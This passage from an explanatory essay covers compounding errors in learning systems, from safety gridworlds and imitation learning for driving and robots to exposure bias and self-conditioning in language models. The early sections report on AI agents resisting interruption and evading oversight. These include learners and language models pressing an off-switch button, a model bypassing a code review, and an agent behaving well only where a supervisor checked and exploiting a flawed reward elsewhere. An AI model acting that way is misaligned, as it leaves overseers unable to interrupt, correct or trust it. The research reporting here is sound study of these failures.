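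They suggest solving this by having the designer choose which action the learner records, as with the gust of wind on the ledge. In the whisky world, the program would record the intended move, so the staggering would count as part of the environment and even Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. In the off-switch world, the program would record the executed move, as Rainbow did after the change, and Q-learning would ignore the interruptions.

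This also answers Leike and colleagues' question of whether an off-policy algorithm could be robust to self-modification. It can, if the designer decides in advance to treat the modification as part of the environment. But the designer has to distinguish each kind of interference from the others while the agent is running. Suppose a robot's arm stops halfway through a movement. The robot should learn from this if the motor is failing, but not if a supervisor has pressed a button. A program that logs only the commands and the resulting movements can't tell these cases apart.

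Recording the intended action also has a mathematical limit, since it works only if the modification depends on what the agent intends to do in its current state. A supervisor might instead inspect the whole neural network or test the policy in a different situation. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment with simulated oversight, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation the supervisor checked and to exploit a flawed reward outside it.

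### Language models in the same worlds

Two studies from 2026 tested language models in these gridworlds. Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a written description of how each grid worked, which didn't mention safety. The models' parameters stayed fixed, but after every three attempts, the model reviewed the results and wrote new instructions for itself.

When Claude saw only its rewards, it learned to avoid the whisky after one round, and its return rose from 1 to 44, but it kept pressing the off-switch button. SARSA with executed actions and the evolution strategy also avoided the whisky and pressed the button. However, Claude pressed the button even without any reviewing, so learning from reward didn't create the habit.

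Gallego then added a warning after each dangerous step, and Claude learned to avoid both the whisky and the button. But in the off-switch world, the warning appeared whenever the model stepped on the button, and Claude's new instructions described that tile as a hazard. Learning to avoid that tile doesn't show that Claude would leave a different off switch alone. Gemini seldom pressed the button with or without warnings, so its results provide little evidence about whether the warnings help.

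The pattern was less consistent when Gallego turned the grids into office tasks. In one, a coding plugin gave an immediate reward but corrupted 90% of later actions. Both models learned from reward alone to avoid the plugin. In another, a code review halted half of all software releases, and the model could bypass it. Claude learned from reward alone to stop bypassing the review, but Gemini kept bypassing it in most runs.

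In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models from 2025, describing only the grid and the available moves. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best safety score in the off-switch world, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, so it didn't know there was an interruption to avoid.

The best result in the whisky world is doubtful, although Çağatan and Zhao describe the world as nearly solved. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.87, which is more than the 44 available without drinking. A mix of episodes that avoid the whisky, scoring 44, and episodes that walk straight through it, scoring 51, would produce about this average and roughly the small variation they report between episodes. The whisky may therefore not have impaired the model's moves, because in the original world it raises an exploration rate, which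 a language model doesn't have.

Neither study trained a language model's parameters in these two worlds. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning on smaller models, but in four of the other gridworlds. The result of such training is also hard to predict from Langlois and Everitt's table. In a separate test, where the executed actions tended to be the ones the policy made least likely, they tried REINFORCE, a simple relative of the methods that developers use to train language models. REINFORCE behaved differently from all four algorithms in the table, and they left the explanation to future work.

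Current guidance for AI agents puts less weight on how the agent learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. Doing so would remove the button from the off-switch world, but it wouldn't help with the warehouse robot, which never touches its off switch and avoids shutdowns by staying indoors.

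## Learning to drive from demonstrations: errors the teacher never made

The learners in the gridworlds gathered their own data, so it included their mistakes even when the update rule did not account for them. Behaviour cloning instead trains a policy to reproduce a skilled teacher's actions, one state at a time. It is off-policy in the data sense, because the learner acts only after training, so all the data comes from the teacher and none of it records the learner's own mistakes.

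### A van that always kept to the middle

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes an early example, a network called ALVINN that steered a converted Chevy van. It took a 30 by 32 pixel camera image as input and learned while a person drove, with the person's steering as the correct answer for each image.

Pomerleau noticed that a good driver's demonstrations are incomplete. The driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the network gets no views of the road from near the verge and no examples of steering back. When the network drives, its own small errors will sometimes take the van near the verge.

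He used software to create the missing examples. The program made 14 shifted copies of each image, seven to each side in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres off course. It adjusted the person's steering to suit each new position. He also kept a pool of 200 examples so that training on a long straight stretch wouldn't make the network worse at bends. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that weren't in the training data.

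Pomerleau could calculate how to steer back from the verge, though nobody had demonstrated it, because a sideways shift of the car changes both the camera image and the correct steering predictably. In most tasks, the designer doesn't know in advance which mistakes the learner will make, or can't calculate the right response to them.

### How the errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much error the missing examples can cause. Suppose a trip has T = 100 steps, and in any state the teacher visits, the copy chooses the wrong action with probability e = 1%. A driver who recovers at once from every mistake is in error for 100 × 0.01 = 1 step per trip, on average.

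Another driver has the same error rate on the road but no idea how to get back to it, so every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance of having made no mistake by step t is 0.99^t, and the expected number of steps in error is:

100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

Both drivers would choose the right action 99% of the time on recordings of the teacher's trips, so they can't be distinguished by testing them on such recordings.

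The difference grows with the length of the trip. At an error rate of 0.1%, the driver who never recovers spends about 4.9 steps of a 100-step trip in error, and about 18.8 steps of a 200-step trip. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the steps in error, because the driver has twice as many chances to make the first mistake, and that mistake affects about twice as many steps on average. For the driver who recovers, they only double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

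Ross and Bagnell's general result is an upper limit. If J is the expected total cost of a trip, and no step costs more than 1, then:

J(copy) ≤ J(teacher) + T²e

In the example, T²e is 100, not 37, because e is an average over the whole trip and the errors may all come at the start. Suppose a copy always takes the wrong turning out of the drive but would choose correctly everywhere else on the teacher's route. Its average error rate over 100 steps is 1%, yet it spends all 100 steps in error, so the limit can't be lowered without further assumptions. The same argument applies to a language model that learns from other people's text and then has to continue its own.

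### Letting the copy drive

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to collect the missing examples without having to guess them. They called it DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner drives.
3. For every state the learner reached, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
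4. The new examples join all the earlier ones.
5. The learner retrains on the whole pool, and the process goes back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the designer keeps the policy that performed best in validation. DAgger is on-policy in its states, which come from the learner, and off-policy in its actions, which come from the expert. The expert can also make some of the decisions in the early rounds, because a bad first policy may otherwise fill the training data with situations that a better one would never reach.

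With enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTe + a constant

Here e is the error rate of the best single policy on the states that the learners reached. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert would need three steps to correct any mistake, u is about 3, and a learner with e = 1% on a 100-step trip incurs a cost of about 3 plus the constant. But if a mistake can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the limit is no better than for plain copying. On the cliff grid, stepping over the edge adds 106 to the total cost compared with staying on the path, even if every later move is perfect.

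The definition of u assumes perfect driving after the mistake, the same assumption that led Q-learning along the cliff edge, but here it does no harm. There are two exact ways to divide up a copy's extra cost. One follows the expert's trip and adds up how much worse the copy's action would be than the expert's at each step if the copy drove from then on. The other follows the copy's trip and adds up how much worse its action is than the expert's at each step if the expert drove from then on. The second sum makes the same assumption as u, but it leaves out no later mistakes because it counts each one at the step where it happens.

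Behaviour cloning makes errors rare on the expert's trip, but each one may do a lot of harm because the driver has not practised recovering. DAgger makes errors rare on the learner's own trip, where each adds at most u to the total loss.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear controller learned it from a shrunken image of the screen. With plain copying, more demonstration laps didn't improve the driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and it didn't fall at all after 15. With an earlier method of Ross and Bagnell's, which mixes policies from different rounds at random, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

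In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that copied it never learned what to do when right up against one, and often got stuck there. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but was then given examples of how to get free. It travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, out of about 4,250. The average was 3,030 when the expert made half the decisions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. Ross and colleagues suggest that this version collected more varied data because the expert sometimes freed Mario.

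They also trained programs to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess to help predict the next letter. A program trained with the previous letter always correct reached 83.6% accuracy, and one trained with DAgger reached 85.5%. Mistakes compound only to the extent that they change what the learner sees next, and the gain here was probably small because the picture of the current letter matters much more than the previous guess.

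### Limiting the practice mistakes

DAgger has the same drawback as SARSA on the cliff, since the learner has to make mistakes to learn from them. The game puts a kart back when it falls off the track, but a real car that leaves the road may injure someone before the expert has labelled anything.

Most robot projects therefore use a variant called human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and can take control. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), which trains a robot to fold clothes, the operator lets the robot work until it gets into an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor position, then takes over completely and guides it back. The system records only these corrections and pools them across rounds. The robot still gets into bad positions through its own errors, but the operator limits how bad they get.

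When control passes gradually from a robot to a human operator, the designer has to decide which action to record, as in the whisky and off-switch examples. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), a system for robots with many-jointed hands keeps the last five seconds of movement in memory. An operator who expects a failure or a breach of a safety limit chooses a takeover point within those five seconds. Control of the hand then shifts to the operator over two seconds, while the robot follows a blend of its own command and the operator's. The system stores the operator's command as the example to learn from, although the robot never carried it out exactly.

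When the operator should take over is harder to settle. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which the operator steps in once an error is visible or seems likely, and proposes correcting the robot earlier. Earlier takeovers are safer during training. But Ross and colleagues' guarantee requires the expert's share of the decisions to shrink towards zero over the rounds, so that the pooled data comes to reflect the situations the learner reaches on its own. If an operator always steps in a metre before the verge, the robot gets no practice at the verge, and it may need that practice when it drives without an operator.

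People also have to watch for hours to catch a few errors. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) tries to replace these observers with AI coding agents, which examine a robot's failures and write short control programs to demonstrate the correct movement. This saves labour, but someone still has to let the robot fail before the agents can correct it.

### When demonstrations are enough

Practice is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so it would be useful to know when a learner can do without it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes two opposing results. In the encouraging one, Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that copying need not get worse as the task gets longer.

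A simplified version of the argument counts whole trips instead of steps. Suppose the learner chooses from a fixed set of policies, one of which matches the teacher exactly, and picks one that agrees with the teacher on every step of n recorded trips. A policy that departs from the teacher somewhere on 10% of trips has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of matching the teacher on all of 50 recorded trips. The chance of any departure on a new trip therefore falls roughly as 1/n, however long the trips are.

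The extra cost is at most this chance multiplied by the most that a trip can cost. If every step can cost 1, this limit grows with T rather than T². If the total is capped, for example because a crash counts once and ends the trip, the limit doesn't depend on the trip's length. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who take the error rate per step as given and ask how bad the result could be.

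The argument holds only if some policy in the set matches the teacher and the set doesn't grow with the length of the task. Probably neither learner in Ross and colleagues' two video games met the first condition. A linear controller with a tiny image as input can hardly reproduce a person's steering, and Mario's teacher used information that the learner didn't have. In both games, plain copying stopped improving as demonstrations accumulated, as one would expect if no available policy matched the teacher perfectly.

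A second difficulty is that many actions are continuous. A copy can press the same button as its teacher, but it will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which n demonstrations bring the copy's action within about 1/n of the teacher's, while the probability of an exact match remains zero. Ross and Bagnell would count this copy as wrong at every step, which makes their T²e bound useless here. How well the copy performs depends on whether the small differences grow.

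Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where any disturbance soon dies away, both when nobody acts and when the expert acts. In some of these systems, the learner's error when it acts for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T times its error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If a system is unstable when left alone, the factor can be 2^T, and no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid this in every case.

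A simplified case shows where the growth comes from. Suppose each step multiplies the learner's distance from the correct path by either 1.05 or −1.05, and the learner doesn't know which, because the teacher never left the path. The learner adds a correction of k times the distance, so each step multiplies the distance by either 1.05 + k or −1.05 + k. For any k, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.05 or more. With k = −1.05, the learner returns to the path in one step in the first case but more than doubles its distance at every step in the second. In the main proof's systems, doing nothing would be safe in both cases, but a learner that does nothing isn't copying the teacher.

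The 1.05^T result covers smooth policies that look only at the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same everywhere. In the simplified case, a learner with a memory could avoid the problem by comparing two successive distances to tell which world it is in. Simchowitz and colleagues built a system of the difficult kind and found that diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary copying. Carrying out several actions before looking again improved the results further. With ordinary copying, the error when the policy was run rose during training, while the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Purely random actions did better than any of the learned policies because the system settled down by itself.

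They designed this system to be difficult, so it can't be used to estimate how often a real robot would face such growth. They also prove that the extra error from plain copying grows only in proportion to T if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path and the teacher steers back after disturbances. Pomerleau's shifted images provided something like this spread 34 years earlier.

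### Robots that learn from corrections

Recent results from real robots mostly favour practice with corrections. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) first trained a robot on recordings of people folding a box and hanging up a jacket. On average, the robot got 6.82% of the way through these tasks. After one round of corrections it got 50.68% of the way, and after two rounds 79.77%. The second round helped partly because the robot now reached later stages of the task, where it made new mistakes that people could then correct.

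Some of this improvement may have come from something other than learning to recover. The first policy had learned only from people, so the corrected runs were also its first examples of a robot doing the task. After two rounds, training on the operator's interventions alone gave 69.77%, ten points less than training on the complete runs, so the parts that the robot did correctly by itself were evidently useful too.

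In *RoboPrompt* (2026), people steered a robot with occasional prompts as it inserted bread, hung up a cup and pushed a ball. The robot's success rate rose over the rounds on all three tasks, while the number of prompts it needed fell or stayed about the same. DAgger's theory requires this pattern, in which the expert gradually withdraws.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, question how much compounding error contributes to a copy's problems. Robots that learn by copying often do best if they carry out several actions before looking again, although this makes them slower to react. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up, but Zeng and colleagues suspected that the main cause was that the teacher relies on memory that the robot lacks. A person who pauses to line up a part knows how long the pause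 has lasted, but a robot that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell, so it may keep lining up the part until time runs out.

They tested this in four simulated tasks by replacing the human demonstrators with automatic ones that acted only on what the robot could see. The advantage of acting without looking disappeared, and robots that looked again after every action did best. The advantage returned in one of the tasks, attaching a leg to a table, when they added pauses and repeated movements to the automatic demonstrator's behaviour, with timing that the robot couldn't observe.

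On the same table task, Zeng and colleagues tried to reduce compounding error directly. Compounding error did seem to matter with only 100 demonstrations, since even a robot with a memoryless teacher did best when it carried out four actions at a time. Going from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations made little difference to the best number of actions to carry out at a time. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each, fixed simple failures such as missing the hole, but when the teacher had a memory, the robot still lined up the leg over and over. The corrections came from the same teacher and contained the same unexplained pauses, so they may have reinforced this behavior.

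This comparison covers one simulated task, and it measures how often a robot should look, which is only an indirect sign of compounding error. The corrections could still raise the success rate without changing the best interval. Even so, the robot that endlessly lines up fails differently from the van at the verge, because the robot is in a position its teacher often visited and makes a movement its teacher often made there. Showing it more past frames was a better remedy. With 1,000 demonstrations and 12 to 20 frames, robots that looked again after fewer than four actions succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best robot with two frames.

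## Exposure bias in language models: does one error lead to more?

A language model can make further mistakes when it continues from its own errors, much as ALVINN could have done near the verge. During pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from earlier tokens that somebody else wrote, which is called teacher forcing. Suppose the training text says that the capital of France is Paris, and the model predicts "Lyon". Training corrects that prediction, but the model still predicts the next token from text that says "Paris". When the model is in use, nobody replaces "Lyon", so the model has to continue a kind of sentence that it rarely saw in training, a mismatch known as exposure bias.

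*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning in which the model learns to imitate whoever wrote the text. Ross and Bagnell's upper limit on total error, which grows with the square of the length, therefore applies to language models too, though real models may stay far below it.

### Scheduled sampling

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed an early remedy. For each token, the training program randomly chooses whether the model sees the real previous token or one that it generated itself. The program mostly chooses real tokens at first, because an untrained model generates nonsense, and mostly chooses generated tokens later.

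In a test on image captions, scheduled sampling raised the CIDEr score, which measures overlap with captions written by people, from 89.5 to 92.1. It also contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. A model that saw only its own words throughout training scored 49.7. Replacing real words with random ones from the dictionary raised the score to 90.9, more than half of the improvement from scheduled sampling. So on this measure, much of the benefit may have come from training with noise rather than from practice with the model's own mistakes.

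Huszár (2015) objected in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling teaches the wrong thing. Unlike DAgger, it has no expert to consult, so it trains the model to predict the next word of the original sentence, even if that word doesn't fit what the model has just written.

Suppose half of the training texts are "good morning" and half are "thank you". The program picks "good morning" but replaces "good" with the model's guess, "thank". The correct second word is still "morning", so this example trains the model to write "thank morning". If the program always replaces the first word with the model's guess, the model learns that "morning" and "you" are equally likely after either word, and half of what it writes is nonsense. If the program replaces the first word half the time, the model still gets the second word wrong a quarter of the time, however much data it has.

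Huszár proves that the training objective of scheduled sampling is inconsistent, which means that even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its best solution isn't the true distribution of text. As the share of real words in the training input shrinks to zero, the best solution is to learn which words are common at each position and ignore all earlier words. Such a model recovers from mistakes because its earlier words don't influence its later ones. Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling may have done well in practice because training stopped before the model reached that solution.

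### The exponential-decay argument

According to a popular argument, long answers are hopeless for any model that writes one token at a time. If each token is wrong with probability e, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no errors is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes a talk in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument.

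The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that the model never repairs them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Exposure bias violates the independence assumption, but it doesn't make the formula's prediction any worse. If one wrong token ruins the answer, later errors make no difference. The chance of an error-free answer depends only on how often the model makes an error after correct text. Exposure bias matters for answers that could still have been right after a mistake, because it adds more mistakes or makes the first one harder to repair.

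The prediction changes if a language model can recover from its errors. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track at each step. Suppose the chance of going off track is 1% per token and the chance of returning is 20%. In the long run, the language model is off track about 5% of the time (0.01/0.21), whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. Miranda suggests testing whether language models paired with a proof checker behave this way, but doesn't report any results.

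*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and a reference text, and assumes that later tokens never reduce this distance, which rules out repairing an error. That is reasonable if every line has to match the reference. But if a model writes a wrong sum and then corrects it, the error doesn't matter to a user who only wants the final number.

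Another objection is that most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements suggesting that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If 90 tokens in an answer of 1,000 are critical, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are safe, the answer is correct about 40% of the time, compared with once in 23,000 if all 1,000 tokens had that error rate. But if the critical share stays at 9%, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues predict a gentler decline because they expect the number of critical tokens to grow more slowly than the text, but they haven't measured this growth.

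The formula can also support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistakes. A model that is 99% accurate per step can complete 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore make a task ten times as long feasible.

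### Recovery and drift in ordinary prose

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested exposure bias by training a model on Wikipedia articles, giving it either a real passage or one it had generated to continue, and scoring the next 20 tokens. Starting from real text improved the standard quality scores by about 1% or less, and the advantage didn't grow as the passages went from 20 tokens to 60. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have done much better after real text, especially after a long passage. Human raters also saw little difference in quality. They rated the continuations of real text about 3% higher for consistency with what came before, though the model's own passages were worse to begin with.

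He and colleagues then shuffled the words of the real passages. Continuations of the intact passages scored 6% to 10% higher than continuations of the shuffled ones, but this gap shrank as the model kept writing. The model could evidently return to ordinary prose after a nonsensical start.

These scores mostly measure whether the text resembles Wikipedia. In one example, the model continued its own passage about an air force officer with a fluent but implausible account of him flying jets and Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. He et al. also point out that a model that ignores all previous words would easily pass their test. So would the model that scheduled sampling produces in Huszár's extreme case.

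Arora and colleagues found more accumulation over longer texts. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 20,000 openings from Wikipedia and let it write until the text was up to 512 tokens long. At each token, they compared its probabilities with those of a version of GPT-2 that had further training on Wikipedia. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution lies from another. The excess error is:

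(R − nε) / nε

Here R is the total divergence along the text the model wrote, n is the number of tokens, and ε is the average divergence per token on real text. If errors did not accumulate, R would equal nε and the excess would be zero. The excess was 61% when GPT-2 always chose the most likely token, 39% when it sampled from its probabilities, and 25% when it sampled with extra randomness.

Arora and colleagues describe the total error as growing nearly quadratically, because the excess rose roughly in proportion to length. But over 512 tokens, they measured only about 1.6 times as much error as there would be without accumulation, while the theoretical limit is 512 times. Length may also explain part of the disagreement with He and colleagues. If the excess for ordinary sampling reaches 39% at 512 tokens and grows in proportion to length, it is only about 5% at 60 tokens.

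Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, doesn't capture this accumulation of errors. It measures how well the model predicts each token of real text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. In Arora and colleagues' data, log perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on real text, but at only 0.4003 with the error per token on the model's own text. For the same reason, the two drivers in the previous section looked alike when tested on recordings of the teacher's trips.

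Errors accumulated most when the text was obviously repetitive. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely token, it repeated one sentence about a naval blockade over and over. About 90% of its four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 19% for ordinary sampling and 3% for human text. How tokens are chosen doesn't affect ε, so the difference must come from the model's own earlier text, which it was continuing.

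The reference model may also be unreliable on such strange text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) examined a student model with 4 billion parameters trained on a larger teacher's text. As the text got longer, the difference between predictions on the student's text and on the teacher's text grew for both models. Some of the drift that Arora and colleagues measured could therefore come from their reference model.

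In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied in theory when next-token prediction should make errors accumulate. If one of the available models matches the source of the text exactly, errors needn't grow with length, as in the previous section's argument about whole trips. If none does, training can pick a model much worse than the best available one. They measure how far a model is from the source by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole texts. In their difficult cases, the best model's squared distance is ε², but next-token prediction picks a model with a squared distance of roughly nε² for texts of n tokens, up to a ceiling. For texts of 1,000 tokens, a squared distance of 0.0001 could become about 0.1.

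They also prove that no training objective that adds up a loss token by token can avoid this growth in every case, including the objectives that online imitation methods like DAgger use. Another statistical method avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. These worst-case results don't show how much error a particular model accumulates, but they suggest that accumulation is more likely when a small model imitates a much larger one, or when a model of limited size learns from all the text on the internet.

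### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether wrong answers lead to more wrong answers using a task with exactly one correct answer at each step, which makes it a better test than fluent prose. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its value, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The task requires no planning and no facts from outside the prompt.

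They count a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. This way, one slip doesn't make every later turn count as an error.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on.

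This decline could be due to the length of the conversation or to the mistakes in it. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but the smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so length alone reduced their accuracy. As the share of errors in the history rose, the models became less accurate, including the largest ones.

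Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a long list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which may be why extra size helped with long conversations but not with the effect of earlier errors in them.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for errors that make later ones more likely. If q is the error rate after a correct history and each earlier error adds c to the chance of another, the error rate at step t is approximately:

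q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the error rate at step 50 is about 11%, and the expected number of errors over the 50 steps is about 2.1 instead of 0.5. The paper offers this only as a rough illustration and doesn't fit it to any model.

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. At turn 100, they were about as accurate with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right rather than continue the text. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so wrong totals had little chance to affect later ones. Simply prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

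Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in a single turn, because they could write out their intermediate steps. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. These results are for models from 2025.

Prompting the models to check their previous total had mixed results. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled up their context (the limited amount of text a model can take in), and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

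Shortening the context worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, presumably because the context then contained fewer of its old mistakes. The task allows this because keeping a running total requires only the latest total and the next value. Dropping earlier turns would be harder in a proof, where later steps can depend on earlier ones.

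Self-conditioning may also affect more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read through annotated failures from three tests of AI agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the test, looked like self-conditioning. Many involved an agent repeating an action that had already failed. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because it's often unclear which step was the mistake, and an agent might repeat an action because it doesn't know what else to try.

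### Old errors and new ones

A running total can stay wrong even if the model makes no new mistakes. If an error at turn 20 makes the total 10 too high and the model adds correctly after that, the total is still 10 too high at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues' measure would count one error, but a user would see 81 wrong totals.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separates the parts of such a task. For each of 400 records in a ledger, a model must increase a counter by one, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead. Serval gave Qwen3-8B this task 20 times on each of two computers, without reasoning.

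The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either computer. Errors in processing the current record stayed fairly steady, at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step on the first computer. But the rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Overall accuracy would therefore decline, as it would under self-conditioning, but much of the decline had another explanation. Codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier could occur only late in the task, and the model also began to mistake new codes for old ones. It didn't get worse at recognising codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier.

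Serval then tested what happens after an error by adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it, although it correctly added one at each later step. When a reminder of the true count appeared before each new record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

The counter was also easy to disrupt. With a block of irrelevant text before each record, it went wrong at some point in all 20 runs on both computers. In a separate test of 200 steps with the same disruption, it failed in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when the true count appeared before each record. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, 4 stayed correct until the end, 4 recovered for a while and then failed again, and 5 never recovered. The reminders came from a program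 that already had the right answer, and a real system may not have such a program.

### When models repair their errors

These results suggest that an error does the most damage when the next step builds directly on it and the model doesn't work out the right value from anything else, as with Serval's counter. Errors do less damage to the prose of a Wikipedia article, because many continuations are acceptable and a clumsy sentence doesn't force the next one to be clumsy. But a model can continue fluently from a false statement without ever correcting it, so good prose after an error doesn't show that the model has returned to the truth.

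Models can also repeat wrong answers when they have all the information they need to solve the problem from scratch. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models a question again after a conversation that contained an uncorrected wrong answer. In GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrong answers in the context reduced performance by 38% on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on coding problems. Gemini could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, so reasoning doesn't always protect a model as well as it did in the running-total task. In smaller models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. For a user with a persistent bug, starting a new conversation may work better than asking again in the same one.

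Training can make models more likely to correct their own mistakes, but training on artificial mistakes is not always enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into worked solutions and trained models to recognise and correct them. The idea came from robotics and self-driving cars, and resembles Pomerleau's use of shifted camera images. The training did not significantly improve performance even on simple tasks, and models that noticed a mistake in their own work often repeated it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the artificial errors and the models' own, which mattered even when the artificial set covered the models' errors well.

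Nam and colleagues also used artificial errors, but had more success. They placed wrong answers in the conversation, let the model write its own reply, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct replies. In conversations that contained mistakes, these models did 43% to 60% better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Nam and colleagues' models practised correcting wrong answers in their own words, while Wu and colleagues' models learned from corrections written for them.

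## A three-card game: a model that expects its future self to play badly

Q-learning on the cliff ignores mistakes that the learner will make. A learner can also make the opposite error and allow for mistakes that it would never make. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen when a model learns to predict other players and then has to play the game itself.

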